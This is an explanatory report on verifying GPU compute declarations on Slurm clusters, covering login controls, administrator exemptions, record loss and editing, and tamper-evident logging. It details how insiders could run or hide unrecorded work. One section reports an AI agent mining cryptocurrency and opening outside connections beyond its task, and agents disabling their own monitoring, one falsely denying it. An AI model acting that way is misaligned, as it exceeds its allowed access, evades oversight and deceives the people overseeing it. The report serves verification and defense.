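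A verifier can test much of the claim without reading the log. Using an ordinary account with no job running, the verifier tries to log in to each node, and every attempt should fail. While running a job that requested one GPU, the verifier should be able to use only one, whether from the job itself or from an SSH session attached to it. The session should close when the job ends.

These tests show the cluster's state only at the time of testing. If each node in the invented cluster has eight GPUs, one node that lacks the login rule all month leaves 5,760 GPU-hours, or 0.8% of capacity, open to unrecorded use. The verifier would therefore need to repeat the tests unannounced or see a trustworthy history of every node's configuration.

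If the controls held on every node all month, ordinary users could not have used any of the 72,000 GPU-hours logged as idle. Administrators could have, because the login rule does not apply to them.

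## Administrators and owners who can work outside the record

An ordinary user who wants to use GPUs without leaving a job record has to find a gap in the configuration. Administrators write the configuration, and some of them must be able to enter a node when Slurm fails. What they could hide depends on which parts of the cluster they control.

### Who could hide what

The table assumes a Slurm cluster whose operator has closed the gaps for ordinary users and assigned each role to a different person. On a small cluster, one or two people may hold most of these roles.

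| Role | What it could run unrecorded | Records it could change | Traces elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account coordinator (manages the members and limits of one Slurm account) | Nothing more than any other user | Which account a job in its own group counts against | The controller's log; Slurm's list of account changes |
| Scheduler administrator (runs Slurm, without root access) | Nothing directly, but could withdraw nodes for someone else to use | Comments and account names on jobs; the stated reason for withdrawing a node | The controller's log; the nodes' logs |
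| Root on a node | Any program on that node's GPUs | The node's own logs and the readings it sends out | Log copies on other machines; network traffic; power use |
| Root on the controller | Slurm jobs, by turning accounting off | Any job record before it reaches the database; the controller's log | The nodes' logs of what they launched; power use |
| Database administrator | Nothing | Any entry in the job history | The controller's and nodes' logs; old backups |
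| Cloud provider | Anything on machines that it has not rented out | Its own bills and measurements; the job history too, if it runs Slurm for the customer | The customer's invoices; the provider's electricity bills |
| The operator as an institution | Anything | Every record it holds | Only what outsiders hold, such as a provider's bill or copies that the verifier already has |

Root access on a node is the most useful single role for hiding a run, because someone with it can start a program without Slurm, which leaves no job record to delete.

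The roles also overlap more than the table shows. Most Slurm clusters authenticate requests with MUNGE, a tool that relies on one secret key stored on every node. Anyone with root on a node can read the key and forge requests in a scheduler administrator's name. An operator who gives a contractor root on a single node may therefore also give them control of much of the scheduler.

### Letting administrators skip the job check

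The login rule that turns away anyone without a job on the node always admits root, but many administrators log in under their own names. SchedMD explains that a site can admit them too by adding a second login module, pam_access, which reads a list of permitted groups. SchedMD's example lists a group called "wheel", a traditional Linux name for administrators. The result depends on which module comes first.

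| Order of the two rules | Administrator has a job on the node | Administrator has no job on the node |
|---|---|---|
| Job check first, then the list | The session joins the job | The list lets the administrator in, although an "access denied" message still appears |
| List first, then the job check | The session stays outside the job | The list lets the administrator in |

If the list comes first, members of the group skip the job check. Putting the job check first improves accounting, but only for administrators who already have a job on the node. In either order, an administrator without a job can still log in, and Slurm does not account for anything that person runs.

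Administrators need some exemption to make repairs. A node that has stopped responding to Slurm can't run jobs, so a rule that required a job for access would lock out the person sent to fix it. An engineer may also need to inspect a node where somebody else's job is misbehaving.

Some sites extend the exemption beyond people with root access. In *Temporarily bypassing pam_slurm_adopt.so*, L'Hommedieu (2024) asked other Slurm administrators how to let a group of users onto compute nodes without giving them administrative powers. One replied with a rule that admits users listed in a file. Another, Mick Timony, described a site that admits its DevOps team and research computing consultants to all compute nodes and lets each group run a different set of privileged commands.

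A verifier therefore needs to know who is on the exemption list as well as who has root. The list is a text file that anyone with root can edit, so a copy from the day of the inspection is weak evidence of who was exempt during the rest of the month.

An operator can make the exemption much less of a problem by requiring administrators to run GPU-heavy work as Slurm jobs whenever Slurm is working on the node. Restarting a service or reading an error log barely uses a GPU. Testing a repaired GPU may load it fully for hours, but once Slurm is working on the node again, the test can run as an ordinary job under a maintenance account. With this requirement in place, a GPU that is busy for a long time with no job attached needs a better explanation than that an administrator was fixing it.

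### Nodes that the scheduler has stopped using

The invented cluster's log lists 36,000 GPU-hours as "under repair". To take a node out of service, an administrator marks it as drained in Slurm and enters a reason. The accounting database can store that reason with the time and the administrator's identity, which is more than it holds about an idle node. But the reason is free text, so an administrator can easily enter "GPU fault" for a node that has no fault.

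A drained node may still work perfectly. It has power and a network connection, and people on the exemption list can still log in. It is a better place to hide a run than an idle node because Slurm will not send it anybody else's job.

When nodes are withdrawn during the month matters more than the total time withdrawn. If each node has eight GPUs, 36,000 GPU-hours could be 75 separate repairs that each take one node out for 60 hours, or 60 nodes withdrawn together for 75 hours. The scattered repairs would be of little use for a large training run, which needs many connected GPUs at the same time. Withdrawing 60 nodes together would give someone 480 GPUs for just over three days, so a verifier should ask when each node left and returned.

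Operators also have good reasons to withdraw many nodes at once. *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers* (Davenport, 2026) describes the University of Bath's cluster Balena, where emptying the machine of jobs before an update could take a week or more. Nodes that finish their last jobs early then sit unused until the others are ready. A verifier who treated every mass withdrawal as suspicious would flag routine maintenance, so the operator needs supporting evidence, such as software versions before and after an update. The supplier may have a record of a part replaced after a hardware fault, but a fault fixed by a restart may leave no evidence outside the operator's own systems.

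The operator may instead have handed the nodes to a different scheduler. Suppose it moves ten nodes, with 80 GPUs in total, from Slurm to Kubernetes for ten days, which amounts to 19,200 GPU-hours. If the nodes stay in Slurm's configuration, its log may list them as down. If the administrator deletes them from the configuration, the capacity recorded in Slurm falls to 700,800 GPU-hours for the month and Slurm's figures still add up.

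Nothing improper has happened at that point, but the Slurm log no longer covers the whole cluster, and Kubernetes keeps no equivalent job history unless the operator adds one. The declaration then needs both schedulers' records and a handover list showing, for every hour, whether each node was under Slurm, under Kubernetes or in repair. Without the list, the operator could submit two accurate logs that both leave out the same ten nodes.

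### What happened in known cases

Most public cases of people diverting research computers involve cryptocurrency mining, which earns money by doing huge numbers of calculations. Like training, mining keeps processors busy for long periods. But miners usually have to contact a server on the internet to get paid, while a training run can do all its work inside the cluster, so mining is probably easier to detect from network traffic than a hidden training run would be.

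CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, hired a contractor in January 2018 to work on data archiving and software support, and gave the contractor access to its servers and supercomputers. According to iTnews' *CSIRO IT contractor spared jail for mining Monero on supercomputer*, a magistrate said the contractor had installed and run mining software and 2,903 command scripts on two high-performance computers. The mining earned $9,422 in just over a month, and CSIRO put the cost of the lost capacity at $76,668.

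The Australian Federal Police's *Sydney man sentenced for unlawful cryptocurrency mining using CSIRO supercomputers* (2020) reports that CSIRO discovered the mining after noticing a serious impairment of its systems. Police searched the contractor's home in March 2018, and he pleaded guilty in 2020. The court sentenced him to 15 months, to be served in the community.

Neither account mentions job records. If the scripts went through the scheduler, the log would have listed them under the contractor's name, but nobody questioned them. If they bypassed it, the log would have been no help. Either way, the slowdown exposed the mining, and a more careful insider would have avoided a slowdown by using only idle machines.

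The intrusions of May 2020 began when intruders logged in with stolen SSH credentials. Nearly a dozen European supercomputers went offline at the same time, according to RWTH Aachen's *Protecting the HPC account with MFA* (2023). Researchers often have accounts at several centres, so a key stolen at one could give access to machines at another.

Davenport, who led Bath's response, says the university learned of the attack from a warning on a mailing list for British computing centres. On the evening of 12 May, Bath's system administrator saw no sign that the intruders had root access, but by the next afternoon believed that the intruders had compromised Balena. That night another centre sent round the names of two hidden files, one that gave the intruder root access and one that was "probably a toolkit for manipulating log files". In *Recent Attacks Against Supercomputers* (2020), Cado Security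 examined samples of the second tool and found that it removed the attacker's traces from several log files.

Sources disagree about whether the intruders wanted to mine cryptocurrency. EGI (2020), a federation of European research computing centres, referred to mining malware "in some instances", and CryptoSlate reported that one mining program ran only at night. The Block's *Academic super-computers targeted by malicious crypto miners* (2020) reports that the University of Edinburgh denied that the incident on its ARCHER supercomputer was related to mining. Davenport suspects that the mining was camouflage. Cado Security describes two separate incidents, one with mining traffic and one with the log cleaner, but logins from the same compromised machine in Krakow appear to link them.

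How the intruders got control matters more for the reliability of logs than their motive. They started with ordinary users' credentials, gained root and brought a tool for cleaning up afterwards. None of these accounts reports that job records revealed the attack or that the cleanup tool touched them. Davenport notes that the clusters' operators still don't know how the intruders got root.

Neely, an editor at the security training organisation SANS, was more optimistic about detection, commenting in a newsletter that unexpected jobs on a supercomputer "raise flags immediately" (SANS, 2020). That may well be true of jobs in the queue, which other users can see and complain about, but a program that root starts directly on a node never appears in the queue.

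In a similar American case that has yet to come to trial, prosecutors accuse two men of breaking into the networks of at least four universities between mid-2016 and late 2019 (Kapko, 2026, *Officials extradite Canadian man to US for alleged cryptomining spree*). The men allegedly stole credentials, installed rootkits (software that conceals an intruder's presence) and made at least one supercomputer mine cryptocurrency.

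### When the insider is an AI agent

*Let It Flow*, a paper from a team affiliated with Alibaba, describes a case in which no person chose to misuse the hardware. The team was training an AI agent by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. The agent could call tools and run code in an environment that was meant to be closed.

*Let It Flow* (2025) reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers early one morning, including attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside attacker. When the violations kept recurring, the team compared the firewall's timestamps with its own system readings and training records, and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with particular episodes in which the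 agent had been running code.

The agent had used the team's training GPUs for mining and had opened a remote connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address. Its tasks required neither. The team's description of how it found out does not mention job accounting logs. They might not have helped, since the GPUs were already allocated to training and a scheduler would presumably have counted the mining hours as part of that job. In the terms of the earlier table, this would be a failure of accuracy in a complete and unaltered log. The clue came from the firewall, which recorded network traffic separately from the training software.

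AI agents can also weaken the systems meant to monitor them. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports two such cases, which OpenAI disclosed in October 2026. One agent turned off automatic alerts to the security team while working on a repair, because it had misapplied an earlier instruction not to send messages. Another removed a monitoring component from a program it was migrating, then falsely told the user it had not. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

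These incidents concerned safety monitoring rather than job accounting, and OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation for the behaviour. But accounting on a Slurm cluster is also a setting that someone with the right access can change. An agent that maintains the cluster could turn it off, or leave a node out of it, while trying to complete an ordinary task. Verifiers should therefore ask which software agents have root access, as well as which people, and the operator should be able to identify who or what made a given change.

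### Safeguards against one rogue administrator

Operators can make it much harder for one person to work unrecorded. Three common measures deal with different parts of the problem.

Under two-person approval, an administrator can't open a root session on a node or change the accounting settings until a colleague agrees. The approval system also records the request. Its weak point is the emergency account that most sites need in case the approval system fails. The operator can keep that account's password under seal and investigate every use.

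Separate custody means nodes send their logs directly to a server run by another team that has no access to the nodes. The log cleaner used in the 2020 attacks could delete traces on a machine the intruder controlled, but could not by itself reach copies elsewhere. Someone with root access can still stop a node from sending logs, although a node that suddenly stops sending them should attract attention. Neither these copies nor cryptographic protection would help detect a program that the node never logged.

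The third measure replaces permanent SSH keys with credentials that expire after a few hours. Davenport points out that an administrator who holds a user's public key cannot tell whether the user has protected the matching private key. A thief cannot use an expired credential, and the service that issues credentials keeps a list of who could have entered and when. RWTH Aachen responded to the attacks by protecting cluster accounts with multi-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity. This makes a stolen key less useful, but neither multi-factor login nor expiring credentials would stop someone like the CSIRO contractor, who had genuine access.

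All three work best when the administrators act independently. Suppose one administrator in 50 would agree to hide a run. If a root session needs two administrators and their choices are independent, the chance that both would agree is 1 in 2,500. If the operator's management orders the run, their choices are no longer independent, because the same manager can instruct the person who asks for access, the person who approves it, the team that holds the logs and the team that issues the credentials.

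The safeguards still have some value in that situation, because more people have to know about the run. Any of them might refuse or report it, and whistleblower programmes are among the verification methods that Baker and colleagues discuss. But this depends on the staff's willingness to speak and their legal protection if they do. A verifier can't infer either from an approval log, which would look the same if everyone had gone along with the plan. An operator can fairly offer these measures as evidence that no lone employee ran a hidden job, but they provide little evidence about whether the operator itself ran one.

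### Records held by a cloud provider

If the operator rents its GPUs, a second company already keeps records of them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving such companies a formal role in AI regulation. They would keep records of their customers' computing, verify some of their customers' claims and, in some cases, cut off customers who break the rules.

The proposal used Executive Order 14110, President Biden's order on AI, as its case study. Under the order, the US government was starting to require cloud providers to identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend these requirements to domestic customers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which removed the legal basis they had hoped to build on. Their assessment of what providers can see doesn't depend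 on the order. They based it on interviews and on the privacy policies of large and small providers.

| Information | Do providers already collect it? | Can the customer distort it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware rented and hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly or not at all |
| Power use and network traffic between nodes | Yes, for maintenance | Yes, by changing the workload, probably at a cost in speed |
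| How busy each accelerator and its memory are | Some do | Yes, by changing the workload, probably at a cost in speed |
| Code, data and training settings | No | The provider normally can't inspect them |

Suppose the operator of the invented cluster rents all 1,000 GPUs. The provider's bill for the month would be for 720,000 GPU-hours. If the operator had left 100 rented GPUs out of its declaration, the bill would still include them, so it is good evidence of how much hardware the operator rented from that provider. The operator may have other GPUs elsewhere.

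The provider's bill is poor evidence of what the GPUs did. A customer who reserves a machine for a month normally pays for every hour, busy or idle, so clusters A and B from the earlier example would receive the same bill. The provider's power and network readings could distinguish them. Heim and colleagues judged that providers could probably use such data to recognise large-scale training and estimate how much computing it took. They thought providers could not check details, such as which data went into a model, without seeing the customer's code or data.

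If a provider runs Slurm for its customers, and its staff control the central controller and the accounting database, a customer's administrators can't quietly edit the job history. But the customer often keeps root on the nodes and can still start programs there that the provider's Slurm never handles. To find those programs, the verifier would need both the job history and the provider's readings from the same nodes.

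The provider also has to be independent of the customer in practice. Heim and colleagues note that some leading AI companies have exclusive partnerships with their cloud providers. A provider that gets much of its income from one customer, or has invested in that customer, has a reason not to scrutinize it too closely. A verifier should therefore not assume that the two companies are independent, but the provider's records are still more useful than the customer's own, because hiding a run would require people at both companies to cooperate.

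Other AI companies run their own data centres, so no outside provider keeps a second set of records. Heim and colleagues wanted their rules to cover these companies too, by treating the part of the company that supplies the computing as a provider. A company then couldn't escape the rules by calling its computing internal, but the same company would run the training, keep the job history and report on both.

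## Lost and altered records, and how to make tampering show

Login rules and limits on administrators reduce the number of workloads that run without a record. But a record Slurm writes can still disappear or change before a verifier reads it, and on real clusters much of the loss is accidental.

### Records that never reach the database

If slurmdbd, the program that passes records to the database, stops responding, the controller keeps running jobs and queues its messages to slurmdbd. SchedMD explains that the controller saves this queue to disk when it shuts down and delivers the records once slurmdbd returns. If the queue fills before then, the controller starts dropping messages.

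ManKier's *slurm.conf*, a copy of SchedMD's manual page for the main configuration file, gives the default limit as 10,000 messages, or twice the number of jobs the controller can hold plus four times the number of nodes, whichever is greater. The invented cluster, with 125 nodes and Slurm's default maximum of 10,000 jobs, could queue 20,500 messages. Each job needs at least two, for its start and its end. A cluster with a few hundred long jobs a day could go weeks without the database before losing records, but one with 3,000 short jobs an hour would start losing them in under four hours. SchedMD's *Ticket 21698* (2024) lists network faults, a crashed program and an overloaded database server as common causes of such outages.

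Senator (2018), in *Ticket 5534*, reported that Slurm had discarded records during a study of its failure modes at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the US. Senator asked SchedMD for a setting that would make Slurm refuse new work instead, arguing that where oversight is a high priority, losing records can be worse than not running jobs. About two weeks later, jobs on a secure production cluster had wrong or missing end times, which led to errors in the laboratory's oversight reports. SchedMD added the setting in Slurm 20.02, so an operator can now have the controller shut down when the queue is full.

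A verifier should ask for that option. Without it, an operator who wants to lose a record can take the database offline and let the queue overflow. The number of lost messages is also a poor measure of how much computing is missing from the records, since a single message may concern a ten-minute test or the 192,000 GPU-hours of the supposed weather simulation.

The queue also carries reports of nodes going up and down. In SchedMD's *Ticket 5875* (2018), a cluster had almost 8.2 million messages waiting, and Slurm was discarding these reports. In the invented cluster, they are the main evidence for the 36,000 GPU-hours "under repair".

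Crashes can cause smaller losses. In *slurmdbd.conf*, SchedMD suggests that very busy sites save new records to the database about once a second instead of continuously, and says this carries a very small risk of losing unsaved records if slurmdbd crashes. Its FAQ also covers how jobs submitted immediately before a controller crash could be lost.

### Jobs without an end time

Sometimes the database records the start of a job but not its end. In Slurm's terminology, this is a runaway job. Slurm reports it as still running, and its recorded run time keeps growing (Andrus 2019, *sacct end time for failed jobs*). Coffey (2018), in *Runaway jobs issue*, reported about 56,000 runaway jobs on one system and could not clear them.

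Slurm has a command for repairing these records, but it does not recover the missing time. According to SchedMD's *sacctmgr*, the command marks the job as completed and sets its end to the time it was submitted, became eligible to run or started, whichever is latest. That is normally the start time, so the job's recorded use falls to zero. If the 400-GPU job in the invented cluster lost its end time and an administrator ran the repair, 192,000 GPU-hours would move from "allocated" to "idle". The entry would still show the job's name and start time, but a verifier who only added up GPU-hours would miss the job.

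Before the repair, the same fault makes the total too large, which is easier to notice. In *Ticket 4253*, Jacobsen (2017) found that after a controller crash, the supercomputer Edison seemed to have delivered twice its maximum possible hours in a day. Slurm's own command for finding runaway jobs had not listed the jobs responsible, one of which had 5,000 nodes.

### Purging and optional accounting

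An operator can also delete old records on a schedule. Slurm keeps everything by default, but a site can set it to purge job records after a number of months, days or hours. SchedMD gives 12 hours as an example. The purge deletes the records permanently unless the operator also turns on archiving. Archives go by default to the machine's temporary directory, which is a poor place to keep evidence.

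Summary totals for each account have their own purge setting, so they can remain after the individual job records are deleted. A verifier who visits once a year might learn that the physics account used 50,000 GPU-hours in March but not which jobs used them. Operators may delete job records for innocent reasons, since a large database is slow and hard to manage. A verifier therefore has to agree on a retention period with the operator before verification starts.

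Some clusters never collect the relevant data. Slurm's accounting is off until an operator chooses where to store it, and the "nojobs" option lets a site keep users and usage limits in the database without storing any jobs. Slurm also doesn't track GPUs by default. ManKier lists the default resources as processors, memory, nodes, energy and a few others. An operator who forgets to add GPUs may have a full job history that doesn't show how many each job received. The verifier could then only put an upper limit on each job's GPU count, by assuming the job had all the GPUs on its nodes.

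On clusters with several GPU models, the database may also record the wrong model if it tracks only specific models and a job requests a GPU without specifying which model.

### Editing the history by hand

Anyone with write access to Slurm's accounting database can change any entry with a one-line command. Under SchedMD's setup instructions, Slurm's database account has full rights over the job history, and the account's password is stored in slurmdbd's configuration file.

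Administrators edit these databases, usually for good reasons. In *Ticket 5875*, a wrong start time on a reservation was blocking a queue of 8.2 million messages. An administrator changed the time directly in the database, which took 0.03 seconds, and the queue began to clear. *Ticket 5934* concerns a software fault in two 2018 releases that could lose accounting records. SchedMD's support staff told the customer they could either accept zero usage for the affected jobs or take the real run times from notification emails and type them into the database. In *sacct end time for failed jobs*, another administrator recalls editing entries by hand so that they had "feasible start and end times".

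A dishonest administrator could use the same commands to shorten a training run, give it to another user or delete it. Slurm itself has few ways to reveal this:

- **The list of changes.** slurmdbd records who changed users, accounts and similar settings, and when. A change made directly in the database does not go through slurmdbd, so it doesn't appear there. The operator can also purge the list.
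- **The request log.** An optional setting makes slurmdbd log the sender and type of every request it receives. It misses direct edits for the same reason.
- **Job numbers.** Slurm numbers jobs consecutively, so a deleted job leaves a gap. But a dropped message can leave one too, and an administrator who shortens a job instead of deleting it leaves none.
- **Summary totals.** Slurm calculates these separately from the job records, so a careless edit leaves them out of step. A careful editor has Slurm recalculate them, as Jacobsen planned to do after an honest correction.

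Some changes don't need database access. SchedMD documents a command that changes selected fields of a job's record, including its comments and its "TRES" (Slurm's term for countable resources such as processors and GPUs). Another command loads archived records into the database from a file. An administrator could write such a file by hand to insert records of jobs that never ran.

### Flaws in Slurm's accounting permissions

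Slurm gives its administrators different ranks, but several published flaws weaken any argument by an operator that only a few named people could have altered the records. *CVE-2025-43904* (2026), from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw in Slurm versions before 24.11.5, 24.05.8 and 23.11.11 that let an account coordinator promote a user to full administrator. Its severity score is 4.2 out of 10.

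A later batch of fixes came in 2026. Wickberg announced in the release notice *Slurm versions 26.05.4, 25.11.8, and 25.05.9* that staff with Slurm's middle level of privileges had been able to alter administrators' accounts through the accounting database. Slurm had also accepted cluster names with characters that were unsafe in a database query, a type of flaw that can let a sender add their own commands. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-65139* (2026) lists 3 September as the publication date for the cluster-name flaw, but SchedMD had told its support customers on 19 August.

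MUNGE, which authenticates requests on most Slurm clusters, had a serious flaw. Wickberg (2026), in *MUNGE security issue (CVE-2026-25506)*, warned that an attacker who exploited it to get the secret key would undermine Slurm's security, and advised sites to treat the flaw like one that gives local users root access.

These flaws matter mainly when the operator claims that no employee or intruder acting alone changed the log. A verifier should then ask which versions of Slurm and MUNGE the cluster ran throughout the month.

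### A hash chain over four jobs

Tamper-evident logging is meant to make changes to records visible when permissions fail to prevent them. The simplest version is a hash chain, in which each entry carries a number, here called a link, computed from the entry and the previous link.

In a toy version, the chain starts at 1, and each new link is 31 times the previous link plus the job's GPU-hours, divided by 997, keeping only the remainder. Job 1 used 80 GPU-hours, so its link is 31 × 1 + 80 = 111. Job 2 used 16,800, so the sum is 31 × 111 + 16,800 = 20,241, which leaves a remainder of 301. Suppose someone then changes job 2's record from 100 GPUs for a week to 10 GPUs for a week.

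| Job | GPU-hours as logged | Link as logged | GPU-hours after the edit | Link recalculated after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 111 | 80 | 111 |
| 2 | 16,800 | 301 | 1,680 | 136 |
| 3 | 2,400 | 764 | 2,400 | 634 |
| 4 | 960 | 716 | 960 | 674 |

An auditor who recalculates the links gets 136 for job 2 where the log has 301, so the check fails at that job.

The toy rule is easy to cheat. If the editor also raised job 4 from 960 to 1,002 GPU-hours, the last link would return to 716. Real systems use a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, which covers the whole record and has 2²⁵⁶ possible results. Cryptographers design these functions so that nobody can, in practice, find a second change that restores the original link.

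Even with a perfect hash function, a chain that only the operator holds gives little protection. The editor can replace every link from job 2 onwards with the values in the last column, and the altered log passes the check. The editor can also delete job 4 without failing the check, because the remaining chain ends correctly at 764.

### Keys that the machine erases

Recalculating the links is easy because anyone can apply the rule. One remedy is to compute each entry's check value, then called a tag, with a secret key and to destroy the key after use.

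1. The auditor chooses a starting key, keeps one copy and puts another on the machine.
2. When job 1's record arrives, the machine calculates a tag from the record and key 1.
3. The machine derives key 2 from key 1 using a function that nobody can run backwards, then overwrites key 1.
4. It repeats this for every record. After job 4 it holds only key 5.
5. At the audit, the auditor works out all the keys from the starting key and checks every tag.

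An intruder who takes over the machine after job 4 finds key 5 and can forge the records of job 5 and every later job. Without keys 1 to 4, the intruder can't create valid tags for altered records of the earlier jobs. *Accountability of Things* (2023), which proposes a logging scheme for smart devices, credits Bellare and Yee with naming this property "forward integrity". Schneier and Kelsey published a related scheme in 1998.

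An intruder may still be able to cut off the end of a log unnoticed. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib et al., 2025) shows how this works against KennyLoggings, an earlier system that stores its tags unencrypted. The intruder deletes the latest entries and presents the tag that was correct before they were added, and the shortened log passes verification. The paper's own system, Nitro, keeps a single running tag for all entries so far and encrypts any copy it saves, so the intruder can't recover an old one. The saved copies also help the auditor find how far the log is intact.

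The method works only if the suspect gains root after the machine has overwritten key 1. A cluster operator has root from the first day and could copy key 1 before then, which would let them rewrite the whole log with valid tags. Erasing keys therefore protects well against an outside intruder, or an employee who gains root in the middle of the month, but not against the machine's owner.

### Merkle trees

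Checking a hash chain means going through every entry, which is slow for a long log and forces the operator to reveal all its jobs. A Merkle tree avoids both problems by combining hashes in pairs. For the four jobs:

1. Hash each record separately.
2. Hash the results for jobs 1 and 2 together to get A, and those for jobs 3 and 4 together to get B.
3. Hash A and B together to get the root, one short value that depends on all four records.

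Suppose the verifier holds the root and wants to check job 3. The operator hands over job 3's record, the hash of job 4 and A. The verifier hashes the record, combines that hash with job 4's to get B, then combines B with A and compares the result with the root. The verifier never sees the other three records.

The proof grows by about one hash each time the log doubles. For a log of a million jobs, it contains about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. In 2009, Crosby and Wallach applied such trees to tamper-evident logs and showed how a short proof can establish that today's log contains yesterday's unchanged.

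That makes audits less work, but a verifier still needs a root it can trust. Operators who alter a job record can build a new tree with a new root, just as they can recalculate a chain. They can also build two trees, one with the training run and one without, and show them to two different verifiers. Both verifiers' checks will succeed, and they will discover the difference only if they compare roots.

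### Checkpoints held by an outsider

To keep the operator from rebuilding the log unnoticed, someone else has to hold a copy of its latest link or root. The operator could send the latest value to the verifier every hour. If the verifier already holds 716 for the toy log, it can reject an edited log that ends in 674 or a shortened one that ends in 764.

Hourly checkpoints for 30 days come to 720 hashes, or only about 23 kilobytes. The verifier doesn't need to see any job when a checkpoint arrives, which matters to operators who treat their workloads as trade secrets.

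A checkpoint can reveal only changes made after it to the records it covers. Someone can still alter records written since the last checkpoint, and could have altered older records before the first one was made. For example, an operator that signs an agreement in December could rewrite its records from January to November, build a valid chain over them and submit that as its first checkpoint.

The table compares the methods. The middle columns assume that the verifier holds no checkpoint.

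| Tampering | Hash chain or Merkle tree | Erased keys, intruder arrives later | Hourly checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone edits one old record and nothing else | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Someone edits an old record and rebuilds everything after it | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| Someone cuts off the end of the log | Missed | Detected if old tags are encrypted | Detected, except for entries since the last checkpoint |
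| The operator shows two versions to two readers | Missed unless they compare | Missed if the operator kept the starting key | Missed unless they compare checkpoints |
| The operator rebuilds the log before the first checkpoint | Missed | Missed if the operator kept the starting key | Missed |
| The software writes a false entry in the first place | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The last row is the problem that Dai and colleagues demonstrated with AI agents' records.

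### Protecting logs in the kernel or in separate hardware

Recent research has concentrated on system audit logs, which record entries much faster than a scheduler's logs do. They record system calls, the requests programs make to the operating system, for example to open a file or start another program. Investigators use them to reconstruct break-ins. An intruder who gains root will try to delete the evidence, sometimes before the machine has finished writing it to disk.

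Nitro handles this inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, pre-checked programs there without changing the kernel. Nitro tags each entry immediately and replaces the key, so by the time the intruder has root, the keys for the entries about the break-in should be gone. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues assume that the intruder can't read keys from kernel memory before gaining root, and that the machine regularly sends its logs to a trusted one.

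They compared Nitro with QuickLog2, a 2022 system that also uses changing keys, on virtual machines with 36 processor cores. QuickLog2 added between 16% and 895% to the processor time of the test programs. In seven stress tests, it couldn't keep up and dropped between 31% and 98% of log entries, while Nitro dropped at most 2.2%. In tests with everyday programs such as a web browser, Nitro performed more than four times better than QuickLog2 on average.

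The team also added its cryptography to eAudit, a fast logger without tamper protection. Overhead rose about sixfold and data loss about 35-fold, so the team concluded that designers have to plan logging and cryptography together.

Other systems put the log where the main operating system can't rewrite it. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues describe several:

| System | Where the protection sits |
|---|---|
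| HardLog (2022) | A separate small computer that receives selected critical events as they happen |
| OmniLog (2023) | A separate board that covers more kinds of event |
| NoDrop (2023) | A protected region of memory on Intel processors |
| SGX-Log (2017) and Custos | A sealed-off area inside Intel processors |

Logging systems that use special hardware can prevent tampering as well as reveal it. Software such as Nitro can't prevent it, because an intruder with root can always wipe the disk. The hardware systems that wait for each entry to reach safe storage slow programs down. HardLog and OmniLog are slower than NoDrop, according to the same paper.

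These logging systems should be fast enough for job records. Even a cluster that starts 3,000 jobs an hour creates only a few records a second, while a busy machine can make a huge number of system calls a second. The owner's control of the hardware is a harder problem. The systems are built to withstand an intruder who has taken over the operating system, but a cluster's owner can also open the case, replace the board or start the machine without the logger. A verifier who suspects the owner would need to choose the device, seal it and inspect the seal.

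### What schedulers offer today

Slurm uses cryptography to authenticate requests and launch jobs, but SchedMD's accounting instructions describe no hash chain, tag or outside checkpoint for the job records in the database.

In Flux, a scheduler developed at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, users sign their job requests, and a small privileged program on the node checks the signature before starting a job in the user's name. If the operator kept those signatures, they could help show that a particular user requested a particular job, which would make it harder to invent jobs in someone else's name. They would not show that the list of requests is complete, because an administrator can delete a signed request as easily as an unsigned one. If the signature relies on a MUNGE key, anyone who holds the key can forge signatures.

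### A design for job accounts

An operator could build a tamper-evident account around an existing scheduler. For the invented cluster, it might work like this:

1. **Record every GPU every hour.** A program on each node writes one entry per GPU, listing the jobs that used it and for how long. If there were none, it writes "under repair" or "nothing ran". It should check the GPU itself instead of copying Slurm's allocation, or an engineer's unscheduled run would go down as "nothing ran".

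2. **Number the entries.** Each GPU has its own sequence, so after 30 days its last entry should be number 720. Unlike a gap in Slurm's job numbers, a gap in this sequence always means that an entry is missing.

3. **Add new entries instead of changing old ones.** The start and end of a job are separate entries. If an end time is missing or wrong, the administrator adds a correction that refers to the original and explains how they know the right time.

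4. **Send a checkpoint every hour.** The operator puts the hour's entries in a Merkle tree, links its root to the previous hour's and sends the result to the verifier, who returns a signed receipt. If there are several verifiers, they compare what they received.

5. **Agree in advance what happens after a fault.** If a node with eight GPUs is offline for six hours, 48 GPU-hours have no entry. The operator reports them as missing and can't fill them in later from memory.

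The month comes to 720,000 GPU entries, one for each GPU-hour of capacity, or 144 megabytes at 200 bytes each. Slurm can already supply much of the job data, since it can run a script of the operator's choice whenever a job finishes. The operator would also set the controller to shut down rather than discard records, and turn off purging for the agreed period.

This would make it very hard for a database administrator to hide the week-long job on 100 GPUs afterward. The job would appear in 16,800 hourly entries under 168 checkpoints, and the verifier would already hold every checkpoint except perhaps the last.

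How much the account proves depends on who is lying:

| Claim | A few dishonest employees | A dishonest operator |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has changed or removed an entry since its checkpoint | Supported | Supported |
| Every declared GPU has an entry for every hour, apart from the reported gaps | Supported | Supported |
| Nobody has corrected a checkpointed record without leaving the original in place | Supported | Supported |
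| Nothing ran on the GPUs marked "nothing ran" | Supported if those employees don't control the program that writes the entries | Not supported |
| Each job did what its name suggests | Not supported | Not supported |
| The cluster has no undeclared GPUs | Not supported | Not supported |

A dishonest operator could still make its software record "nothing ran" for 100 busy GPUs all month. That would take 72,000 false entries, and the operator would have to commit to them each hour, before it knew which hours the verifier could check against other evidence. If a power reading later showed that those GPUs were busy at 3 a.m. on day 12, the operator could not go back and add a job it claimed to have forgotten.

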